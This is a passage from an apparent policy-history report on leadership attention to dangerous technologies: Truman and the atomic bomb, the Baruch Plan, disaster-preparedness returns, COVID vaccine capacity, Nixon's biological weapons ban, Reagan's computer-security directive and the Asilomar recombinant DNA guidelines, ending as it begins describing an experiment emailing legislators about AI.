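Other scientists, Szilard and 69 colleagues, petitioned Truman directly in July. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had first been told the full surrender terms and given a chance to accept them, and to consider the danger of an arms race. According to Ord, Truman never saw the petition because it went through James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that summer and opposed the petition. The Allied ultimatum to Japan, issued from Potsdam later in July, did not mention a new kind of weapon.

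Even Roosevelt's doubts did not reach Truman. The Hyde Park aide-mémoire said only that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", and that the Japanese should be warned. The American copy was misfiled because of its code name, "Tube Alloys", and American officials did not learn of its terms until late June. Bernstein finds no sign that anyone noticed the cautious wording at that point.

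Historians have long argued about why Truman decided to use the bomb. Stimson defended it in 1947 as a military necessity. Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) gave much more weight to intimidating the Soviet Union, and others have pointed to hatred of the Japanese. Bernstein concludes that Truman mainly wanted to end the war quickly and saw the effect on the Soviet Union as a further advantage.

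In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein (2025) questions the belief that Truman decided to use the bomb. His summary of the book, *What You May Not Know About Truman*, quotes Groves's description of the president's role as "noninterference". Wellerstein thinks Truman made only one real decision about the bomb before Hiroshima, which was to support Stimson in keeping Kyoto off the target list.

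Kyoto, Japan's historic capital, was the top candidate on the target list, and Groves wanted to bomb it. Stimson was determined to spare it and asked Truman to back him. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) summarises Wellerstein's view that Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima, leading Truman to believe that he was choosing a military target over a city full of civilians. On this account, Truman was probably sincere when he told the public that Hiroshima was a military base.

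The best evidence for this is Truman's journal. The Publishers Weekly review of *The Most Awful Responsibility* notes an entry in which he wrote that military personnel would be the target. He wrote it before the attack, so it could not have been a response to criticism of the bombing. But he may have written what he wanted to believe, and Stimson had told him in April that the bomb could destroy a whole city. Even if Truman was sincere, he could have asked what surrounded the military base.

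Bernstein and Wellerstein, writing fifty years apart, disagree about why Truman did not challenge the plan he inherited from Roosevelt. Bernstein, the earlier of the two, argues that Truman depended on Roosevelt's advisers and had neither the confidence nor any incentive to question the plan of a president he admired. Wellerstein argues that it was largely because Truman was mistaken about the facts. If Wellerstein is right, a better briefing might have changed what Truman did, whereas Bernstein's account implies that Truman would probably have left the plan alone even if he had been well informed.

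Stimson's intervention is a clear example of an official changing an outcome, since Groves would presumably have bombed Kyoto without it. However, it did not reduce the use of the bomb, because the crew attacked another city instead. If Wellerstein is right, it also left the president with a false impression of the target.

### The halt after Nagasaki

Wellerstein thinks Truman did not learn that Hiroshima was a city until 8 August, when the attack on Nagasaki was already under way, and had not known a second bomb would be ready so soon. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered a stop to atomic attacks and reserved any further decision for himself. He told his cabinet he was horrified at killing "all those kids".

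The order may not have spared any city in 1945, because the next plutonium bomb would not have been ready until after Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. The order mattered more for who controlled the weapon afterwards. In July 1948, during the Berlin airlift, military leaders pressed for access to atomic bombs. Truman refused, telling them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. He also did not use it in the Korean War, although he transferred a small number of bombs to military custody. Wellerstein credits him with helping to establish the expectation that nobody would use nuclear weapons in war again.

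This is good evidence that a president's attention could change policy on the bomb once he had the facts. It is harder to show that another president would have acted differently. Ross finds the book convincing overall but thinks it needed to support its claim about Truman's lasting influence by tracing that influence through later administrations. Truman also authorised the hydrogen bomb despite his dislike of the atomic bomb.

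### From the Acheson–Lilienthal Report to the Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, officials could discuss international control openly, but they had few ideas ready. In July 1945, Stimson had thought the United States should insist on a more liberal Soviet Union before cooperating on the bomb. By September he considered this hopeless and instead proposed that the Soviet Union refrain from building a bomb in return for peaceful atomic technology and a promise not to use the weapon. He did not explain in his memorandum how to detect or punish cheating, and some of those at the cabinet meeting on the proposal thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Stimson was about to retire, which Zaidi and Dafoe suggest made an idealistic proposal less risky for him. They also suggest that officials who are leaving office may be unusually open to such ideas.

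Bush drew up a more detailed plan in November, which would have expanded information-sharing and inspection in stages before the United States gave up its bombs. But nobody was clearly in charge of the policy. Bush complained to Stimson that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". In December Byrnes went to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission.

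To prepare an American proposal, Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Oppenheimer led its consultants and drafted most of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, finished in March 1946.

The consultants judged that inspection alone would not stop a country from secretly making a bomb, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium and thorium and run every activity with a military use. Countries could still operate power stations, with fuel that the authority had "denatured" by adding a material meant to make it useless for bombs. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed, each side would have some on its territory and neither would be at the other's mercy. The United States would hand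 over its facilities and weapons in stages, but could go on making bombs until the authority existed.

The plan had several weaknesses. Denaturing does not work as the consultants hoped, and they admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse it. Other scientists and Groves criticised this part soon after publication. The consultants also left open whether the authority would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that enforcement relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, so the scheme depended on good relations between the United States and the Soviet Union.

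In March Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch knew little about atomic energy and chose friends and associates as his advisers. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote their plan. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan.

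| Issue | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An international authority owns all uranium and runs all dangerous activities | The authority runs dangerous activities; private firms can mine and refine | No international ownership |
| Violations | Openness and cooperation give warning | Swift punishment, which no country can veto | Each country punishes violations under its own laws; the Security Council veto remains |
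| Order of steps | The United States hands over plants and bombs in stages | A survey of Soviet resources comes first | Countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months |

### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of steps in Baruch's plan was a serious obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources while the United States still had its bombs and had revealed nothing comparable. The United States could then have abandoned the process and lost little. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of their uranium resources and of the state of their research, and that the plan required them to give up both at once.

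The veto probably mattered less, although it attracted more publicity. Baruch wanted to prevent the Soviet Union from using its Security Council veto to block its own punishment. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann saw that the veto would be irrelevant in a crisis, because other countries could respond to a violation, by war if necessary, whatever the council decided. Baruch made it harder for himself to compromise by telling the American public how important the issue was.

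Gromyko's plan was just as unacceptable to Washington, because the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Moscow offered it for propaganda. They conclude that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda too. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, by contrast, calls Baruch's proposal an "early, serious attempt" at control. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

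Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch, but a more tactful negotiator could have removed Baruch's additions without resolving the basic conflict that Zaidi and Dafoe see between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown a potential enemy much of what the Soviet Union wanted to hide. Stalin opposed even foreign inspectors, and the consultants' version was in one respect more intrusive than Baruch's, because an international body would have owned the mines on Soviet territory.

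### Secrecy, domestic politics and a brief opening

Secrecy made it harder for American leaders to judge the advice they received. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was confident partly because he believed the United States and its allies could monopolise uranium, but he kept that effort secret, so few people could challenge his reasoning. Bush, Conant and Szilard expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case widely. Truman's belief in a long monopoly came directly from Groves, and it gave him little reason to make early concessions.

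Even the armed forces lacked basic facts. One plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs the country had. He also could not easily compare the experts' advice, because Groves controlled so much of what they could say.

Domestic politics also hindered international control. Congress was still deciding whether civilians or the military should run atomic energy at home. Scientists put much of their effort into that fight, which left them less time to examine the plans for international control. The dispute also drew conservatives closer to the military, which opposed both civilian management and international control. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spies reduced support for cooperation even among scientists.

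Despite all this, the State Department had seriously proposed that an international body should own the world's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the fear of atomic war, the recent experience of a terrible conventional war, the creation of other international bodies such as the United Nations, and the prestige of the scientists. But some officials backed international control because it was popular, or because they expected they could blame the Soviet Union when talks failed.

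Hiroshima created an opening for international control in August 1945 that resembles one of Kingdon's policy windows, but the first detailed American plan was not ready until March 1946. By then the spy scandal had broken and the United States and the Soviet Union were in dispute over Iran. This delay is the best argument that earlier attention would have helped. If Roosevelt had asked for a detailed plan when Bohr approached him, Truman could have presented one within weeks of Hiroshima.

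### Would better leadership have prevented the arms race?

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer and better-informed policy would have led to successful international control, because the conflict over inspection and the mistrust between the United States and the Soviet Union would have remained. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and think that only very different circumstances could have prevented it.

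But some of the circumstances they list concern leadership. One is that policymakers might have been far more concerned about a nuclear arms race. Another, which they take from the historian Vladislav Zubok, is that Stalin might have died in autumn 1945 and left successors who were more accommodating towards the United States. Their study is therefore evidence against the idea that modestly better American policymaking would have been enough, but not against the idea that individual leaders mattered. Stalin may have mattered more than anyone in Washington, because of his aims rather than his ability.

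Ord views Bohr's plan more favourably. He argues that it had relatively little downside, since Soviet spies already had access to the most advanced American secrets. But he says it is unclear how much the plan would have helped to avoid a cold war, or whether it was a good idea given what people knew in 1944.

The size of the downside depends on what the Americans would have shared. Telling Stalin that the project existed would have given away almost nothing, because Soviet spies had reported by spring 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. But Ord describes the plan as making the Soviet Union a full partner, which could have given it design information sooner. According to Ord's list, the first detailed description of the plutonium bomb's design reached Moscow in October 1944, after Bohr had met both leaders.

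Roosevelt knew enough to see part of this. Stimson had told him in September 1943 that spies were already sending vital information to Moscow, so he had little reason to think the project's existence was still secret. Bernstein suspects that Roosevelt was instead afraid that a formal announcement would lead the Soviets to ask for a share in the work.

On the other side, Zaidi and Dafoe draw on several historians, including David Holloway, for the view that Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. They quote Gromyko, who was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Gromyko knew Stalin's policy at first hand, but he said this forty years later. He also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons, which leaves open whether Stalin's refusal depended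 partly on what he expected the Americans to do.

The two views are compatible up to a point. Ord mainly claims that the offer would have risked little, while Holloway claims that it would have achieved little. If both are right, Bohr's plan was unlikely to succeed but may still have been worth trying. They disagree over whether Stalin was already determined to build a bomb in 1944. Most of the evidence that he was comes from after Hiroshima. In 1943 the Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and the large expansion came after the Americans had shown that the bomb worked.

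Soviet records from 1943 to August 1945 would be the most useful evidence on whether Bohr's plan could have worked. If Stalin or his advisers had already decided that they needed their own bomb whatever their allies did, the plan had little chance. If they expanded or redirected the programme because they learned that their allies were excluding them, for instance after the February 1945 report on uranium purchases, an early approach might have made a difference.

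Soviet records from spring 1946 could help show how much harm Baruch did. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report leaked in March, almost three months before he presented his own version, so Soviet officials had time to react to the original. If they had privately ruled out international ownership and inspection by then, his changes cannot have been decisive. If they were prepared to accept inspectors in return for an early halt to American bomb production, his insistence on surveying Soviet resources first may have ended a real chance of agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe had relatively little historical work on the Soviet side to use, though new documents continue to appear.

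## What neglect has cost in other fields

A ready plan for international control might have failed in 1945 anyway, so nobody can say how much difference its absence made. Floods, storms and epidemics happen often enough that economists have tried to estimate how much governments lose by preparing too little. Their estimates suggest the losses are large, although these hazards differ in important ways from a new technology.

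### Preparing for natural disasters

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) matches records of natural disasters with federal spending and presidential votes in about 3,000 US counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief but only $195 million a year on preparation, such as building flood defences.

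Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other times, because places that expect hurricanes may both prepare more and suffer more, which would distort a comparison between counties. They also removed the effect of nationwide changes. Finally, they adjusted for earlier damage, because counties tend to receive preparedness money after a bad disaster, and the following years would usually be quieter even if the money achieved nothing. Without the adjustment for earlier damage, preparedness looked about a quarter more effective.

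They found that spending 1 per cent more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. That 1 per cent cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage, so each dollar saved $7.37. Defences also last longer than one four-year cycle. Healy and Malhotra assumed that they lose 6 per cent of their value each year and that the money could otherwise have earned 4 per cent interest. Over four years these rates compound to factors of 1.26 and 1.17, so the total value of a dollar is

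7.37 / (1.26 × 1.17 − 1) ≈ $15.

The standard error of the main estimate implies a 95 per cent range of roughly $3 to $27 for this figure, even if the assumptions about interest and depreciation are right. The figure is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund. If officials fund the most urgent projects first, the next one will return less than $15 on the dollar, though it could still be well worth the money.

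Presidents had little electoral reason to pay for disaster preparedness. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but not grants to local governments for work such as clearing debris. Before the 1988 election, the federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents, most of it on fire department grants that were largely a response to terrorism.

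A large enough disaster can make prevention popular for a while. Experts had called California's levees a "ticking time bomb" before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, and the state's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control the year after the hurricane. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two polls asked different questions, which exaggerates the fall, but agenda theories would predict a decline in concern after a focusing event such as Katrina.

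Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't value prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 per cent would put relief first. Even in the most sceptical groups, including Trump voters and people with little trust in government, most respondents chose prevention. The sample was not random, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting prevention in a survey. But Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention pass as often as others, which is harder to dismiss as empty talk.

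The two findings are compatible if voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, whereas a new floodwall gets little coverage. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If voters are indifferent to prevention, replacing one president with another will change little, since the successor faces the same incentives. But if politicians misjudge their voters, an able leader could spend more on prevention and publicise it without losing votes.

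### Buying vaccines before they work

*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much it was worth to speed up vaccination once the pandemic had begun. Drug companies usually wait until a vaccine has proved safe and effective before building commercial-scale factories, which delays mass vaccination by at least six months. A government can shorten the delay by paying for factories earlier and accepting that some of the vaccines will fail.

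Castillo and colleagues started from the International Monetary Fund's estimate that the pandemic was reducing world output by about $500 billion a month, and doubled it to allow for damage to health and education. The slides for *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021) put deaths at about 300,000 a month. They then modelled how quickly different amounts of factory capacity would vaccinate 70 per cent of the world. A "course" is the full set of doses for one person.

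| Annual capacity (billion courses) | Benefit over two years ($ trillion) | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 33.7 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 14.4 |

The world had capacity for roughly 3 billion vaccine courses, worth about $5,800 each on average. Each extra billion courses adds less than the one before, so this average overstates the value of buying more. According to Castillo and colleagues, a fourth billion would have been worth $989 billion if the factories were ready in April 2021 and $576 billion if they were ready in July, so the three-month delay would have cost $413 billion. Manufacturers were receiving only $6 to $40 a course, so they had little commercial reason to hurry.

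The model assumes that the world would use all its capacity until it reached the 70 per cent target. But many people in rich countries refused the vaccine, and later variants spread even among those who had accepted it. Some commentators believed that every suitable factory was already in use, so more money would have raised prices and produced few extra doses. Castillo and colleagues replied that governments could find out by inviting bids. Errors like these could make the estimate much too high, but the conclusion could still hold, since even a tenth of the July figure, about $58 a course, is more than the highest price in the deals.

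The delay counts as neglect only if governments had usable warning. Bown (2022) records that early in the pandemic, experts proposed advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before it exists. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who belonged to a group giving such advice, complained in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that governments had spent trillions on supporting their economies and "maybe $20 billion or so on vaccines". Tabarrok is also one of Castillo's co-authors, so the estimate comes partly from people defending their own advice.

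### Operation Warp Speed

The US government acted on similar advice sooner than most. In May 2020 the Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to manufacture vaccines while trials were still under way. Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine research at GlaxoSmithKline, led the scientific side, and General Gustave Perna, an Army logistics expert, ran supply. American regulators authorised two vaccines that December, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

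Operation Warp Speed doesn't deserve all the credit. Pfizer, which made one of the two vaccines with the German company BioNTech, took no government money for development, although it had an American order worth nearly $2 billion. Distribution also started badly, reaching about 3 million people by the end of 2020 instead of the 20 million officials had hoped for. But *Why States should invest in vaccine capacity*, from the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy, credits "effective and bold state intervention" for the American and British lead over other large countries in vaccine supply.

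The same administration had given pandemics little attention before 2020. In 2018 the White House closed the National Security Council's office for global health security and reassigned its staff. Trump's officials defended this as a reorganisation, and it is hard to know how much the office would have achieved in 2020. In 2019 the government let funding lapse for PREDICT, a programme that looked for animal viruses capable of infecting people. The national stockpile had also handed out most of its N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and neither the Obama nor the Trump administration fully replaced them.

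Donald Trump was president both before and after the change, so a difference between leaders cannot explain it. The pandemic forced the issue onto his agenda. Good management then seems to have mattered too, because his administration was much better at building a vaccine than at controlling the disease in the meantime. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits in February 2020, and for weeks officials could not tell how far the virus had spread.

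### Nixon and biological weapons

Unlike floods or coronaviruses, biological weapons were a threat that governments could choose whether to develop. The United States had an offensive programme from the Second World War until 1969. Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's secretary of defense, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons soon after taking office, and in May 1969 Nixon ordered one, the first thorough review in more than fifteen years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to wage biological war, while scientific advisers argued that the weapons were unreliable and that the United States did not need them because it had nuclear weapons.

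Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the stockpile. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. This looks like competent leadership, because Nixon asked for the arguments on each side, heard the military's objections and overruled them, and his officials carried out the decision.

It is less clear that another president would have decided differently. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. In the same year, thousands of sheep died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and members of Congress began to criticise the whole programme. The United States also lost little by giving up the weapons, because it had thousands of nuclear warheads, and doing so discouraged poorer countries from acquiring a weapon they could afford. All of this favoured giving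 up the weapons, but Lyndon Johnson had left office without ordering the change.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it includes no inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted these weaknesses partly because they thought that biological weapons had little military value and that a violation would therefore not matter much.

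The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had helped persuade Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992.

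Nixon's attention changed American policy but did not restrain the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying when they said they had stopped. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but the Soviet government was as unwilling to admit inspectors as it had been in 1946. A more attentive American government could at least have looked harder for violations. Western intelligence did not understand the scale of the Soviet programme until another Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

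The convention has some value. Most countries have never built biological weapons, and the ban gives them a reason not to start. The Soviet programme might also have grown without a treaty, perhaps alongside an American one. Even so, a president who gave the subject serious attention and judged the advice well still left the world with a larger biological weapons programme than the one he had closed.

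### Reagan and computer security

Computer security came to a president's attention almost by accident. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory*, excerpted by Barnes & Noble. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later he described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

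Fifteen months after the question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the released text of the directive, warns that foreign countries already had the technology to break into electronic systems and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. The warning came while the internet was still a small network for researchers. Engineers could have changed its design far more easily then than now, and Collingridge thought control was easiest at this early stage.

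The film may have had less influence than the story suggests. CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) includes an early draft of the new directive. An accompanying note, dated 7 September 1983, explains that a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and that the group was working from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The note mentions neither *WarGames* nor Reagan's question. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by an American privacy group, quotes a later NSA memorandum saying that the agency "engineered" the new directive.

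These accounts are consistent if the NSA already wanted more authority and Reagan's interest gave it an opportunity. The group first met less than three months after his question, and its draft added computers to a policy that had covered only telecommunications. In Kingdon's terms, the president opened a policy window and the NSA had a proposal ready. Kaplan (2016) adds that Vessey passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who then became the main author of the directive. Latham was a former analyst at the NSA, the agency that stood to gain from it.

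The directive made the NSA's director the "national manager" for the security of government computers. His authority also covered unclassified information if its loss could harm national security. GAO, the audit office of Congress, at first called the directive a positive step in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). But EPIC recounts that John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, then issued a further directive extending the NSA's authority to computers outside the government. Many people objected to giving a military intelligence agency power over civilian data.

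Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led the opposition. The Computer Security Act, which became law in January 1988, put the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, in charge of protecting unclassified information on federal computers and reduced the NSA to an advisory role in that work. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the bill also required agencies to train their staff and write a security plan for each sensitive system. In 1990 a new presidential directive replaced NSDD-145 and confined the NSA's role as national manager to national security systems.

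The civilian alternative achieved little at first. GAO's *Computer Security* (1990) examined 22 security plans from ten civilian agencies and concluded that the planning process had had limited impact. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread across the internet and disabled thousands of computers. Much worse failures followed in later decades, including the theft, disclosed in 2015, of about 21 million people's background-check records from the government's personnel office.

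The directive was only partly to blame for all this, since private companies designed most of the software and no American agency could have made it all secure. Reagan also asked a good question that his advisers had not raised with him. But a leader's attention lasts for a meeting or two, while the officials who follow up may work on the problem for years. Reagan needed someone outside the NSA to check the plan before he signed it. Congress did that afterwards, and it took more than three years of argument over who should be in charge.

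### Scientists and recombinant DNA

Scientists and a research agency developed the early rules for genetic engineering, with hardly any help from the president. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until the risks were better understood.

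About 140 people, mostly scientists but also a few lawyers and some journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most research could resume if its precautions matched its estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines. Researchers who ignored the guidelines risked losing their grants.

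This worked without a law or a presidential decision. Politicians took an interest later. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976, and Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none. By then further experiments had suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared, and the NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s. Researchers have since done a great many experiments with recombinant DNA, and none is known to have caused an outbreak.

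The lack of outbreaks does not show that the guidelines prevented any. If ordinary recombinant DNA work was never very dangerous, it would probably have been safe under looser rules, and the precautions mostly used up time and money. Even so, the scientists handled their ignorance well by starting with strict rules that were easy to relax, which is close to what Collingridge recommended. Loose rules would have been much harder to tighten after companies had invested in the technology.

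The scientists' problem was also unusually manageable. Few laboratories could do the work, most of the American ones depended on the NIH for money, and a researcher who paused briefly risked little except perhaps losing priority to a rival. Scientists could not have handled a military competition in the same way. The organisers of Asilomar left biological warfare off the agenda, and Biopreparat was already trying to use the same techniques to make weapons. The NIH guidelines also did not bind private companies, although most said they would comply.

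### What the three cases have in common

| Technology | Who paid attention | How competently | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Nixon and his advisers; Soviet leaders in secret | Careful review of American weapons, but no way to check on other countries | The United States destroyed its stocks; the Soviet Union expanded its programme |
| Computer security | Reagan briefly, then the Pentagon and the NSA | A good question, but a plan shaped by the agency that gained from it | Congress moved civilian systems to another agency; many stayed insecure |
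| Recombinant DNA | Scientists and the NIH, with little from presidents | Cautious rules that the NIH could relax as evidence came in | Research resumed within two years; no known outbreak |

Of the three technologies, recombinant DNA received the least attention from presidents and had the best outcome, but it was probably also the easiest to control. Scientists could police themselves because they agreed about the aim and the NIH controlled their funding. Biological weapons involved a hostile government, and computer security involved millions of machines and agencies with competing interests. Presidents are more likely to become involved in hard cases, so a simple comparison of outcomes makes their attention look less useful than it is.

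The cases are better evidence of what makes attention effective. Nixon could close the American programme because he had authority over it, and the NIH could enforce its guidelines because it funded the research. Reagan had authority over federal agencies, but there was no agreement that the NSA should run civilian security. In each case the result depended on whether attentive officials could change the behaviour that caused the danger. A leader who lacks that power must bargain for it with a rival government, Congress or private companies, and these cases do not show that an attentive president will bargain well.

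### Why the estimates do not transfer

Healy and Malhotra could calculate the $15 return on disaster preparedness only because disasters are common. In 95 per cent of their observations, a county had suffered at least one damaging event in the three years before the election, which gave them thousands of cases in which to see whether prepared counties suffered less. There are no such cases for a dangerous new technology that has never caused a disaster, so the $15 figure cannot be assumed to apply to it.

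The expected benefit of preparing for a disaster is roughly

*p* × *L* × *r*,

where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *L* is the loss it would cause and *r* is the share of that loss that preparation would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can spend $1 billion to reduce a $10 trillion loss by 1 per cent. If the chance of the disaster is 10 per cent, the benefit is $10 billion and the programme is an excellent investment. If it is 1 per cent, the programme only breaks even. If it is 0.1 per cent, the government loses 90 cents of every dollar. Records of past floods can distinguish between these chances, but for a new technology, experts may disagree by a factor of a hundred or more, and no data can settle the argument in time.

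The vaccine estimate has a related limit, because Castillo and colleagues made it after the pandemic had begun, when its probability (*p*) was 1. They calculated that having capacity for all 3 billion courses ready in January 2021, rather than half that capacity in April, would have been worth $1.3 trillion. A government deciding in 2018 whether to keep factories on standby could not have counted on the full benefit. If the chance of such a pandemic was 1 per cent a year, the standby factories would have been worth about $13 billion a year, which may still be more than they would have cost.

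The share of the loss that preparation prevents, *r*, is also harder to estimate for a new technology. Engineers know that a higher levee holds back more water, but nobody in 1939 could have said which measures would make nuclear weapons safer, and the consultants of 1946 relied on a method of spoiling nuclear fuel that did not work as they hoped. Governments also react to one another, whereas a flood does not react to a levee. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did not lead the Soviet Union to do the same, and a new weapons programme may prompt rivals to start their own.

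Finally, whether neglect caused a loss depends on what one wanted. Almost everybody agrees that less flood damage is better, but people can disagree about whether the months of delay on the atomic bomb before 1942 were a loss. An estimate of the harm from neglect has to specify whether the government neglected to build the technology or to control it, and the disaster figures don't show how to weigh one against the other.

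### The cost of acting too soon

Governments also lose money and trust when they respond to dangers that never arrive. In early 1976 a strain of swine influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford met leading scientists and in March announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme. The pandemic had not appeared, and the vaccine seemed to be causing about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

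Ford did much of what people ask of an attentive leader. He took an early warning seriously, consulted experts and acted within weeks. His decision may have been reasonable given what he knew, and if the virus had spread, historians might now call him far-sighted. But the vaccination programme damaged public confidence in vaccines, which could make the next real warning harder to act on.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticised officials for treating the decision to make the vaccine and the decision to give it to people as one. Officials had to decide early on production, which takes months, but they could have stored the vaccine and waited for evidence that the virus was spreading. A second outbreak never came. Operation Warp Speed also paid for doses before knowing whether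 the vaccines would work, but the government offered them to the public only after large trials had shown that they did.

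## Experiments on legislators and crisis exercises

Ford's decision on swine flu shows how hard it is to judge leaders from history, because no other president faced the same warning with different advice. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by giving information to randomly chosen politicians and not to others.

Researchers can brief some mayors and not others, but they cannot vary how competent the mayors are. Experiments on politicians therefore mostly test attention and the use of advice, which are only part of leadership capacity.

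### Emails about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what makes legislators take an interest in AI. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages, which combined one of three approaches (a narrative, expert information or a control message) with one of two framings of AI (economic and technological competition, or ethics).

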